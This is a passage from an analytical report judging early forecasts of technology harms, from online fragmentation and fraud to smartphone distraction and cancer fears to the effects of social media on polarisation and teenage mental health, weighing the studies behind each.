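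In 1995, Robert Kraut, a psychologist studying how families used the internet, said in an interview quoted by Elon University that the network made it more efficient to be parochial but also exposed people to interests they would not have met in one small place. He did not know which effect would be stronger.

### Self-chosen news

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the political argument more forcefully in *Republic.com* (2001). He borrowed the idea of the "Daily Me", a newspaper containing only the subjects and opinions its reader has chosen. Sunstein argued that a democracy needs citizens to come across things they did not choose, and to have enough experiences in common to understand one another. He also cited experiments in which like-minded people held more extreme opinions after talking as a group. Of 60 political websites he examined, only nine linked to sites with opposing views,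 while about 35 linked to sites that agreed with them. About half of American households were online by then, so the book barely counts as an early forecast.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested this fear in 2011. They calculated the conservative share of each news source's audience, then compared the sources that conservatives and liberals used. Online, the average conservative visited sites whose audience was 60.6 percent conservative, against 53.1 percent for the average liberal, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap would be 0 if everyone read the same sites and 100 if conservatives and liberals never shared one. Online news fell between broadcast television news, with a gap of 1.8 points, and national newspapers, with 10.4. The gaps were larger in face-to-face contact, at 16.8 points among co-workers and 39.4 among people who discussed politics together.

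Gentzkow and Shapiro explain this partly by the popularity of a few large, fairly centrist sites. People who visited extreme sites also tended to read a lot of other news. The result is hard to reconcile with a public divided into isolated groups, at least in 2009, when most of the data were collected. But the study measured which sites people visited, not which articles they read or what they believed, and a small group could have isolated itself without changing the average much.

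Six years later Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether the internet had driven Americans apart politically. If it had, polarisation should have grown fastest among the people who used it most. Surveys from 1996 to 2016 showed that it had grown at least as fast among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. People's own browsing therefore probably did not cause most of the rise, but the internet could still have affected older people indirectly, by changing the television channels they watched or the politicians they voted for.

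The evidence is mixed. Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues compared states whose laws made it cheaper or more expensive to lay cables. Where those laws had led to more broadband, people were somewhat more hostile to the other party and visited more partisan websites. Andrew Guess and colleagues found that about 44 percent of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy news site during the 2016 election campaign, but such sites made up only about 6 percent of people's news reading, and a small, very conservative group made most of the visits. So fragmentation was probably real for some people but modest for most. This conclusion leaves out experiments on whether Facebook's feed polarises its users, because they concern social media, a later medium.

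If fragmentation were the internet's main harm, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson would have a ranked hit, with a better-specified mechanism than any other forecast discussed so far. If it were not, they would still deserve some credit, because they said what would prevent it. Their forecast is therefore useful but hard to prove wrong. To make it testable, they would have had to say how strongly people preferred others like themselves, which nobody had measured in 1996.

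### Stoll on shopping and unreliable information

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a computer hacker, attacked the internet in a Newsweek article in February 1995. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that his local shopping mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He thought online shopping would fail because the network had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. By 2024 online shops accounted for about 16 percent of American retail sales. Stoll admitted in 2010 that he had been wrong.

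In the same article, Stoll complained that the internet was "a wasteland of unfiltered data". He had searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and got hundreds of files, including a schoolchild's essay and a computer game that didn't work. Nobody had edited or checked the files, and a reader could not tell what to ignore. He also compared online discussion to citizens' band radio, with its false names, harassment and anonymous threats.

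Stoll's reputation has since improved. Howard (2017) notes in *In 1995, this astronomer predicted the Internet's greatest failure* that people had mocked him for decades. That headline is as selective as the mockery was, because it reflects his passage about bad information and leaves out the one about the shopping mall. Unreliable information was one of several complaints in his article, so he has at most a listed hit.

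Both problems Stoll noticed were real in 1995. Companies quickly solved the payment problem, with encryption and card rules that protected buyers, because they could not sell anything online until they did. Nobody stood to earn as much by checking whether pages such as the schoolchild's essay were accurate. Search engines later made it easy to find the date of Trafalgar, but they worked less well for questions where someone gains by misleading people.

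False medical claims could have caused the most deaths of any harm on this list, if they led many people to refuse vaccines or treatment. Most of the evidence on this is about social media posts, and it is hard to separate the effect of what people read from the effect of what they already believed.

### Did anyone rank fraud first?

Of the internet's harms, online fraud causes the largest losses that anyone has counted. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, up from $17.8 million in 2001. Investment scams accounted for about $6.6 billion of the 2024 total. Part of the increase comes from better reporting, but most victims still tell nobody. The Federal Trade Commission adjusted for unreported losses and estimated that American consumers lost between $24 billion and $158 billion to fraud, online and offline, in 2023.

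Some of these victims are people forced to run online scams, far from those who lost money. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office cited credible estimates that criminal gangs were holding at least 120,000 such people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia.

Some of this crime would have happened without the internet. Swindlers had long worked by post and telephone, and some thieves probably switched from burglary to online crime because it was safer. Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about half of all property crime, by number and by value, had moved online. But a swindler in another country could not have reached millions of strangers by post at almost no cost, so the losses would very likely have been smaller without the internet.

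Several people described parts of this in advance. Howard Rheingold, who wrote enthusiastically about online communities, warned in 1993 that people could use a false identity to swindle others, as quoted by Elon University. He saw that a screen removes many of the clues people use to decide whom to trust. But fraud was one of several drawbacks he mentioned of a medium he thought could support grassroots democracy, so this is a listed hit.

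In 1995 Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said that a criminal with a gun might attack one person, but "with a computer network, I can attack a million ..." That reach is what made online fraud such a large problem. Schmidt was talking about viruses, though, which he expected to become an extraordinarily serious problem within a few years, and fraudsters more often persuade people to send the money themselves. Together, Rheingold's point about deception and Schmidt's point about scale describe modern online fraud well, but neither man combined the two.

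A later Vineyard Gazette article on Kapor says deception was so easy partly because the internet's basic protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, are insecure by design and let anyone forge a sender's address. The article also reports the view that either nobody saw the dark side or those who did ignored it. The second explanation is better, since security specialists such as Steven Bellovin and William Cheswick were already writing in 1994 that the problem of network security would not go away. The authorities also knew about fraud, as the Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over an online scam that year, against a man selling bogus credit repair on America Online.

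It is hard to find anyone from the period who ranked fraud as the internet's greatest danger. Pornography provoked a moral argument and privacy raised constitutional questions, but fraud may have seemed too familiar to need new thinking, since police and banks already dealt with it. Even Agre, who thought harder than most people about what would happen to personal records, told his readers not to worry about junk email, which became one of the main ways swindlers reached victims.

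Measured by money lost, then, fraud is the internet's main harm, and the people who forecast it managed only listed hits. But commercial surveillance affects more people than fraud does, worries most of them, and has led to large penalties, such as the $5 billion that Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay the Federal Trade Commission. If surveillance is the main harm, Agre and Hall deserve high ratings. Fragmentation has a weaker case for the web of the 1990s and 2000s, although the people who forecast it produced the best theory. Fraud has the strongest claim overall, because its losses are large and concrete, and because surveillance does some of its damage by helping swindlers choose their victims.

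## Did anyone foresee the main harm of smartphones?

A smartphone is a mobile phone that is also a pocket computer connected to the internet. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and 56 percent of American adults had a smartphone by 2013, so forecasts from the 1990s are clearly early. Most of those forecasts were about ordinary mobile phones, which did little more than make calls. As with warnings about the first computers, this report counts them only if the harm they predicted carried over to later devices.

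### The wallet PC

Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, described the smartphone very well in *The Road Ahead* (1995). His "wallet PC" would fit in a pocket, send messages, store hundreds of photographs, play games, connect wirelessly to the network and use satellite positioning to show its owner's location. Quartz attributes his success to following the trend towards smaller, cheaper hardware. But he expected video on mobile devices to remain expensive and unusual for some time, so he had less reason to worry about how many hours people would spend looking at their screens.

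Gates did discuss one harm, the loss of privacy. In passages collected by Elon University, he asked whether an insurer should be able to search people's purchases for signs of risky behaviour, and whether an employer should be able to build a psychological profile from a job applicant's messages. He also noted that a wallet PC could record where its owner went and every word said nearby. He found such "documented lives" "a little chilling", but thought some people would welcome having an alibi if they were falsely accused.

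This is listed as a correct forecast about privacy, which was one of several concerns in a mostly cheerful book. Gates imagined people recording their movements mainly for their own use, whereas many phone apps pass location data to other companies.

### Brain cancer

In January 1993 David Reynard, from Florida, said on the television programme Larry King Live that a mobile phone had caused or accelerated his wife's fatal brain tumour. He was suing the phone's maker, NEC, and the network operator. According to UPI (1993), he claimed in the lawsuit that the antenna had exposed her to an unsafe amount of microwave radiation in the part of the brain where the tumour grew. The argument was easy to follow because users held a transmitter against their heads. Phone companies' shares fell.

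Fumento (1993), in *Do Cellular Phones Really Kill?*, pointed out that about 180 phone users would get brain cancer that year by chance alone. Reporters and Susan Reynard's lawyer had found fewer than ten cases. Brain tumours caused by radiation also take years to develop, but Reynard's symptoms had appeared within months of her getting the phone.

Phones' radio waves are too weak to damage DNA the way X-rays do, and Time's *Dialing P for Panic* reported that no well-understood mechanism linked them to cancer. But nobody had thoroughly studied the long-term effects. Motorola claimed that thousands of studies had proved its phones safe, but when reporters asked for three, its spokesman could name only one ten-year-old report and two with ambiguous results. A judge dismissed Reynard's lawsuit in May 1995 for lack of adequate scientific support (Gregson, 1995, *Judge dismisses lawsuit that alleged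 relationship between phones, cancer*).

The fear gained official support in May 2011, when the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC (2011), classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It cited an increased risk of glioma, a malignant brain tumour, among users of wireless phones. The classification describes the strength of the evidence rather than the size of any risk.

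Much of that evidence came from asking people with and without tumours how much they had used their phones. In Interphone, a 13-country study published in 2010, the heaviest tenth of users had about 1.4 times the odds of glioma compared with people who rarely or never used a phone. But regular users as a whole had lower odds than that same group. Mobile phones are unlikely to prevent brain cancer, so biased participation or faulty memories probably distorted the results.

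Newer evidence is more reassuring. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no association between mobile phones and head cancers, according to ARPANSA (2024), the Australian radiation safety agency whose researcher led the review. ARPANSA's *New study adds to evidence that mobile phones are not associated with cancer* (2025) reports that a second review found no association with leukaemia, lymphoma, or thyroid and oral cancers. National cancer statistics provide another check. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer* notes that even a small extra risk would produce many additional brain tumours, because almost everyone uses a mobile phone.

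Animal experiments have been more contentious. An American government study found rare tumours in male rats exposed to very strong radio waves, but they also lived longer than unexposed rats, which gave tumours more time to appear. Teams in Korea and Japan then exposed rats to 50 times the whole-body limit for the public, for more than 18 hours a day over two years. Neither found a significant increase in tumours, according to ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer in rats* (2026). Critics quoted in Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* object that using only one dose made it harder to detect an effect. ARPANSA accepts that groups of 70 rats may be too small to reveal a slight rise in a rare cancer.

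A few researchers, including Kundi and Hutter (2026) in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer*, still think phones may make existing brain tumours grow faster. Kundi and Hutter argue that brain tumours take around 30 years to develop, so phones are unlikely to have started the ones studied so far. Faster growth is hard to rule out, but after three decades of heavy phone use, the human evidence makes a large cancer risk very unlikely.

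### Drivers on the phone

Fumento began his article by saying that, until the day before Reynard's broadcast, the greatest danger of mobile phones had been drivers who didn't watch the road while talking. Researchers had been studying the problem since 1969, when the British psychologist Ivan Brown and his colleagues asked men to drive while answering questions over a telephone link. The drivers became worse at judging whether their car would fit through a gap.

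In *Association between cellular-telephone calls and motor vehicle collisions* (1997), published ten years before the iPhone, Redelmeier and Tibshirani used data from real crashes to measure the danger of phoning while driving. They studied 699 drivers in Toronto who owned mobile phones and had been in collisions that caused substantial damage but no injuries. They used billing records to check whether each driver had been on the phone in the ten minutes before the crash, and in the same ten minutes the day before. Because they compared each driver's phone use on the two days, differences between drivers in age, skill or recklessness could not explain the result.

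They found that 170 drivers had used the phone just before the crash, 37 had used it at that time the day before, and 13 had done both. Leaving out those 13, 157 had used it only before the crash and 24 only on the previous day. The ratio is

157 / 24 ≈ 6.5.

Comparing phone use just before a collision with phone use at the same time the day before overstates the risk, because some people were not driving at the earlier time. A survey of 100 participants suggested that about 35 percent were not. After correcting for this, Redelmeier and Tibshirani estimated that using a phone multiplied the risk of a collision by 4.3, with a margin of error from 3.0 to 6.5. They compared this risk to that of driving with a blood alcohol level at the legal limit.

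Hands-free phones appeared no safer than handheld ones, which suggested that talking distracted drivers more than holding the phone did. But a stressful day could cause both more calls and worse driving, so the study did not prove that the calls caused the crashes. It also could not show whether phones increased deaths, because it left out collisions with injuries.

Researchers could test this warning much sooner than the cancer warning because distraction causes a crash within seconds or minutes, while a tumour may take decades to appear. Crashes were also more common than brain cancer. About one person in 50 was in a collision each year, while about one American in 14,000 got brain cancer. Phone companies had also recorded the time of every call, so nobody had to remember how much they had used a phone years earlier.

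Deaths are harder to count. *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026), a report by the US road safety agency NHTSA, records 3,208 deaths in crashes involving distracted drivers in 2024. Crashes in which a driver was using a phone accounted for 437 of these, about 1 percent of all road deaths. Reagan, in *Distracted driving*, considers such figures almost certainly too low, because drivers often don't admit to using a phone and police usually have no other evidence.

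A separate estimate, based on observing drivers on the road, put deaths from all distractions at 10,546 in 2019. If phones were involved in 14 percent of those deaths, as in the police figures, that would be about 1,400 deaths. This figure is only rough, because police may miss phones more often than other distractions, and some of these crashes would have happened anyway.

The smartphone also changed how drivers used their phones. Reagan reports that typing or otherwise handling a phone makes a crash two to six times as likely, whereas later studies disagree about whether talking raises the risk. The share of American drivers seen handling a device rose from 3.0 percent in 2023 to 4.5 percent in 2024, while only 1.9 percent held a phone to their ear, according to NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026). Those who gave warnings in the 1990s were therefore right about distraction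 but underestimated how much drivers would look at their phones.

### Interruptions, compulsion and tracking

People imagined the annoyances of a portable phone long before anyone could buy one. In December 1906 the British magazine Punch printed a cartoon of a man and a woman ignoring each other in a London park while she received a love message and he got racing results on their wireless telegraphs. In 1919 the cartoonist W. K. Haselden drew a pocket telephone ringing at inconvenient moments, including during a concert and at a wedding. Both cartoonists were joking, but they correctly identified distraction from company and constant availability as problems.

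Warnings about compulsive use came later. In 1993 Time described a television reporter as "addicted" to her mobile phone, but only in passing. In 2005 the psychologists Adriana Bianchi and James Phillips published a questionnaire to measure problem phone use. The following year an American dictionary chose "CrackBerry" as its word of the year. The nickname compared the BlackBerry email phone to crack cocaine. These were early warnings about smartphones, but they also described habits that some phone users already had.

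The economist Herbert Simon had explained the danger to attention more generally in 1971, when he observed that abundant information uses up the attention of the people receiving it. In 1998 Linda Stone, a former Apple executive then at Microsoft, coined the phrase "continuous partial attention" for the habit of constantly watching for something new or more important. The phrase describes smartphone use well, but it isn't a forecast of how much harm the habit would do.

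The risk of tracking was clear by 1991, when the computer scientist Mark Weiser warned that networks of small computers able to sense people could give a government extraordinary power over them. In 2003 the geographers Jerome Dobson and Peter Fisher warned that location devices could let one person control another's movements, a practice they called "geoslavery". Phones made such tracking much easier. In one US case, investigators obtained nearly 13,000 location records covering 127 days of a man's life, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for records like these.

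### Attention, sleep and time

The time and attention that people lose to their phones is a strong candidate for the main harm, judged by size of effect. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues tested this with 467 volunteers in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025). They asked half of the volunteers to block the internet on their phones for two weeks and the other half to do the same two weeks later. Everyone could still make calls, send texts and use the internet on a computer.

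The first group's average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Their well-being, mental health and performance on an attention test all improved, while the second group, which was still waiting, showed no change. The second group improved by similar amounts when it blocked the internet. People spent more time seeing friends, exercising and being outdoors, so phone use probably does much of its harm by taking time from these activities.

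Castelo and colleagues report that the improvement in depression symptoms was larger than the average effect of antidepressants, but the comparison is misleading. They divided the average change by how much the changes varied, not by the usual standard deviation between people, which generally gives a smaller number when each person's scores are fairly stable. Their pooled effect on mental health was 0.56. If people's scores before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the equivalent on the usual scale would be

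0.56 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.35.

The 0.8 is an assumption, but a more direct comparison in the same trial gives a similar result. During the first two weeks, people in the blocking group rated their mood 6.6 out of 10, compared with 6.0 in the waiting group, an effect of 0.33. Antidepressant trials compare the drug with a placebo, but these volunteers knew they were getting the treatment and may have expected to feel better.

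Only about a quarter of the volunteers kept the block on for at least ten days. The strength of the habit may be one reason, but people also need their phones for maps, banking and work. About a third did not complete all the surveys, and those who dropped out had worse mental health to begin with. The trial therefore shows that a break helps some willing people, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else.

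The evidence on sleep is weaker. In 2003 the Belgian researcher Jan Van den Bulck reported that text messages were waking some adolescents at night, an early warning about phones in the bedroom. Castelo and colleagues found only a small increase in the hours people said they slept (an effect of 0.14). A 2026 trial, *Progressive Smartphone Restriction Combined with Psychoeducational Guidance and Pre-Sleep Autonomic Regulation*, improved students' sleep more clearly, but it combined phone limits with advice and relaxation exercises, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the phone limits.

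School phone bans have had less effect on learning than many people hoped. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied American schools that made pupils lock their phones in pouches. The analysis covered more than 43,000 middle and high schools over three years, according to Zaske (2026). Phone use fell substantially, but the average effect on test scores was close to zero, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. Pupils did not report paying more attention in class. In the first year, their well-being fell and disciplinary incidents rose, but by the third year well-being had improved and disciplinary incidents had returned to normal.

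David Figlio and Umut Özek found somewhat better results in one large Florida school district, according to Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025). Test scores rose modestly in the second year of a ban that lasted the whole school day, though suspensions had risen in the first year there too. The national result is a better guide to what most schools should expect, because a single district may be unusual. But many of the schools without pouches probably had other phone rules, so the national study does not compare a ban with unrestricted use. Neither study provides much evidence about sleep, since pupils get their phones back in the afternoon.

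### The phone or the apps?

These studies can't easily separate the harm of the phone from the harm of the services on it. Castelo and colleagues blocked social media, games, news and work email on people's phones all at once. People could still use those services on a computer, so the trial suggests that having the internet on a phone matters. But it can't show which services caused the harm, or whether the same phone with different apps would have been harmless.

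Sometimes a harm can't be divided exactly between smartphones and the apps on them. Suppose people lose 10 minutes of sleep a night if they can use a video app only on a desktop computer, 5 minutes if they have a phone without the app, and 40 minutes if they have a phone with the app. The separate effects add up to 15 minutes. The other 25 come from the combination, and removing either the phone or the app would prevent them. The same problem affects claims that smartphones have damaged adolescents' mental health, since many of those claims are really about social media.

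Driving raises this problem too. In one survey, over a fifth of American drivers said they used their phones for video calls, watching videos, social media or something similar on most or all trips. A crash caused by scrolling results partly from an app that holds people's attention, but the driver could not have scrolled without a portable screen.

If harm is measured by lives lost, crashes are the best-supported candidate for the smartphone's main harm. Fumento correctly ranked distracted driving as a greater danger than cancer when only about 4 percent of Americans owned a mobile phone, but that was already a common opinion. If the main harm is lost time and attention, which affects far more people but usually less severely, Stone came closest to foreseeing it by naming the habit accurately. The most heavily publicised early warning, about cancer, was probably wrong, and it drew attention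 away from distracted driving, which researchers had been studying since 1969.

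## Did anyone foresee the main harm of social media?

Many complaints about smartphones are about the social media people use on them. Social media are services such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, where users post material for one another and the company sells advertising alongside it. Pew Research Center found that 5 percent of American adults used social media in 2005 and about half did by 2011. Teenagers joined sooner, and by late 2006, 55 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 who were online used a social network. A warning about adults can therefore count as early if it appeared before about 2011, and one about teenagers if it appeared in 2006 or earlier.

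### How the product changed

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 as a directory of personal pages. To see what their friends were doing, students had to visit the pages one by one, and they soon ran out of new things to read. Most of the features that critics now blame came later.

In September 2006 Facebook introduced the news feed, which gathered friends' latest activity on one page. The same year the designer Aza Raskin devised endless scrolling, which loads more material before the reader reaches the bottom, so there is no obvious place to stop. Facebook added the Like button in February 2009, giving every post a public count of approval. Later that year it began sorting the feed by popularity by default. In a ranked feed, software predicts which posts will interest a user most and shows them first. Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016. In the mid-2010s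 Snapchat added Snapstreaks, which count the days in a row that two friends have sent each other pictures. According to CBS News, two young plaintiffs blamed endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, among other features, in the autumn 2026 case against Meta and Snap.

Facebook in 2004 was a different product from what it later became. To predict compulsive scrolling, a critic would also have had to predict the feed, the ranking of posts and the smartphone.

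### Predators and exposed personal details

The first widespread fear was that strangers would use social networks to find and abuse children. In 2006 it centred on MySpace, then the most popular network in the United States. In June a 14-year-old Texan and her mother sued MySpace for $30 million, saying that a 19-year-old the girl had met there had assaulted her. In July the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries with federal internet subsidies block social networks, but the Senate never passed the bill.

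These warnings came only after the first reports of assaults, and they misjudged the usual crime. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire estimated that offenders who had met their victims online accounted for about 1 percent of arrests for sex crimes against minors in 2006. Most of these offenders had not pretended to be teenagers.

The danger from strangers later grew in another form, sexual extortion. Criminals, often abroad, pose as girls, persuade boys to send sexual pictures, and then threaten to publish them unless the boys pay. Between October 2021 and March 2023, American federal agents received reports involving at least 12,600 victims and linked the extortion to at least 20 suicides. The critics of 2006 were right that strangers would reach children through social networks, but their standard advice, never to meet an online acquaintance in person, does not protect children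 from extortion carried out entirely online.

Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University gave a better warning in 2005, about personal data. They examined more than 4,000 Facebook profiles at their own university. About 88 percent showed a date of birth and 40 percent a phone number, and hardly any students had restricted who could see their profiles. Gross and Acquisti explained that a timetable and an address would help a stalker, that a photograph could identify someone on an anonymous dating site, and that a home town and date of birth could reveal part of a Social Security number, which American banks often treat as proof of identity. In 2009 they tested whether they could predict Social Security numbers, and correctly guessed the first five of the nine digits on the first attempt for 44 percent of people born after 1988.

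In the best-known misuse, an app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook then promised to tell users when apps had misused their data. It told them about two apps out of thousands, according to a New Mexico court order described by Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Users did lose control of their data, as Gross and Acquisti predicted. It is less clear how much this hurt people, and nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica changed many votes.

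### Bullying

Warnings about online bullying are older than social media. In David Finkelhor's survey of young internet users in 1999 and 2000, about 6 percent said that someone had harassed them online in the past year. Megan Meier, a 13-year-old from Missouri, killed herself in October 2006 after a boy she knew through MySpace turned on her. A neighbour had helped to invent the boy, and the story became national news a year later. State attorneys general and MySpace set up a task force, led from Harvard, to study predators. At the end of 2008 it concluded that children faced bullying by other children more often than any other online threat.

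Kathryn Modecki and colleagues combined 80 studies in 2014 and estimated that about 15 percent of adolescents were involved in online bullying and 35 percent in traditional bullying. Many were involved in both. Social media probably let bullies reach their victims during more of the day and in front of a larger audience, but created fewer new victims than media coverage implied.

### Filtered news

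In September 2004, Pew asked internet experts whether, by 2014, most people would use the internet to filter out opposing political views and so divide the public further. 32 percent agreed, and half disagreed or disputed the prediction. Like Sunstein's "Daily Me" and the fragmentation model of 1996, the question was mainly about people choosing for themselves what to avoid.

Eli Pariser, a political activist, argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software was now choosing what people saw online. He had noticed that conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on links from liberals. In his account, the software infers from each click what a user likes and shows more of it, which further narrows what the user clicks on. Users do not choose the filter and cannot see what it has removed. About half of American adults were on social media by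 then, so Pariser only just counts as early, but he clearly described feed ranking when few people had heard of it.

In 2015 Eytan Bakshy and two colleagues at Facebook measured how much the site filtered out opposing political news for 10 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. Ranking made conservatives about 5 percent less likely, and liberals about 8 percent less likely, to see news from the other side that their friends had shared. It therefore filtered out some opposing news but let most of it through. Users' own choices about what to click reduced their exposure by a further 17 percent for conservatives and 6 percent for liberals. However, Facebook had a stake in the result, and users who state their politics on their profiles are not typical.

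### Falsehood and hostility

Most warnings about false stories on social media followed the American election of 2016. In January 2013, the World Economic Forum had written about "digital wildfires", false reports that spread faster than anyone can correct them, but it listed them among dozens of other global risks.

Facebook's staff knew more than outsiders did. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, in an internal presentation in 2016, staff had said the company's own recommendations accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups. A slide from 2018 read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."

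Academics and Meta researchers ran large experiments around the 2020 election to test whether the feed was making Americans more hostile to one another.

- Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a feed in order of time for three months. They spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less abuse but more political and untrustworthy material. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.
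- Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,000 Facebook users, and found no effect on any of eight measures of attitude.
- Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some of 35,000 people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people who left for one. The effect on polarisation was close to zero.

An earlier trial by Allcott and three colleagues, published in 2020, is less comforting. People who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections held views on policy that were about 0.16 standard deviations less polarised. They also knew less about the news, and their dislike of the other party was not significantly lower.

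Critics of the 2020 experiments point out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against false and inflammatory posts during the campaign, so the ordinary feed was unusually mild. The trials also changed participants' feeds but not their friends, newspapers or politicians. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used browser software to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers who saw fewer hostile political posts for ten days felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The content of a feed can therefore affect hostility, but there is little evidence that ranking alone explains much of America's division.

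The most serious accusation against social media concerns Myanmar, where in 2017 the army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 out of the country. The chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media, which in Myanmar meant Facebook, had played a determining role in spreading hatred. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, had told Facebook staff that the platform could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. He was not the first to see the danger, since a false rumour on Facebook had already set off a deadly riot in Mandalay in 2014. But he foresaw much worse violence two years before it happened, when relatively few people in Myanmar were online.

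Nobody can say how many Rohingya would have survived without Facebook, since soldiers did much of the killing under orders. The causal evidence is better for Germany, where Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that anti-refugee posts coincided with more attacks on refugees in places with many Facebook users. The link disappeared during internet and Facebook outages.

### Warnings about mental health and compulsive design

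Robert Kraut and colleagues reported in 1998 that people who used the internet more during their first year or two online became slightly lonelier and more depressed. This was a weak early warning about social media because it concerned email and chat rooms, and most of the effect had gone when the researchers followed up the same families.

Experts expected little trouble of this kind from social media. In 2010, 85 percent of the 895 people who answered another Pew survey thought the internet was mostly good for their social lives and would remain so until 2020. In 2012, Pew asked about young people, and 42 percent of respondents chose a gloomy scenario for 2020 over a cheerful one. The gloomy scenario included shallow thinking, poor social skills and an unhealthy dependence on the internet and mobile devices, but not depression or anxiety.

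The American Academy of Pediatrics published a report on "Facebook depression" in March 2011, when most teenagers had already been on social networks for years. In 2013 Tristan Harris, then at Google, sent colleagues a presentation arguing that a few designers were shaping how millions of people spent their attention. The public argument began in 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge blamed smartphones and social media for a rise in teenage depression that had started around 2012. That November Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said its founders had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology with likes and comments, and that "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains."

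Facebook also collected evidence of harm. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal research that included a 2019 slide reading, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. The figure came from asking girls what they thought had affected them, which is weak evidence of a cause, but it gave the company a reason to investigate before most of its critics had one.

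### How large is the effect on mental health?

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) estimated Facebook's effect on students' mental health by comparing American colleges that got access at different times between 2004 and 2006, much as Gentzkow had used the staggered arrival of television. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

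Most of this harm occurred before Facebook had a news feed, and all the colleges got Facebook years before it had a Like button. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. So the later features cannot explain all of the harm, and a critic in 2004 could have foreseen some of it from the profiles alone.

In the 2018 trial, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,700 adult Facebook users, all willing to stop for about $100, to leave the site for four weeks or keep using it. Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In the much larger 2020 trial, emotional state improved by less, 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, and the Instagram effect came mainly from women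 under 25.

Combining trials has not settled the matter. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and got an average effect of about 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed breaks from social media of about a day, when heavy users may have withdrawal symptoms, with breaks of several weeks, which usually helped. Their objection is plausible, but they divided the trials by length after seeing the results. A 2025 meta-analysis by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues, covering ten trials and about 4,700 people, found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

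Haidt made the strongest case for a large harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015 phones and social media replaced play, sleep and time with friends, and that this caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness. In American surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2011 to 29 percent in 2021. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt described and had found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She thinks young people who are already unwell often use social media more, which would also produce a correlation between social media use and mental illness.

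Researchers disagree partly about which number to look at. In 2019, Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and Twenge replied that this mixed boys with girls and television with Instagram. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain about 2 to 4 percent of the variation. Neither figure shows what causes what. Orben later found that the link varies with age. In British data, heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15.

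Haidt also argues that trials of individuals miss the main problem, because a girl who quits Instagram by herself loses touch with friends who stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found some support for this among American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. This suggests that many users feel trapped, though it does not show that they would be healthier without TikTok.

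In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Social media probably harms young adults slightly on average. It is uncertain whether it harms children more, because nearly all trials of its effects recruited adults.

### The verdicts of 2026

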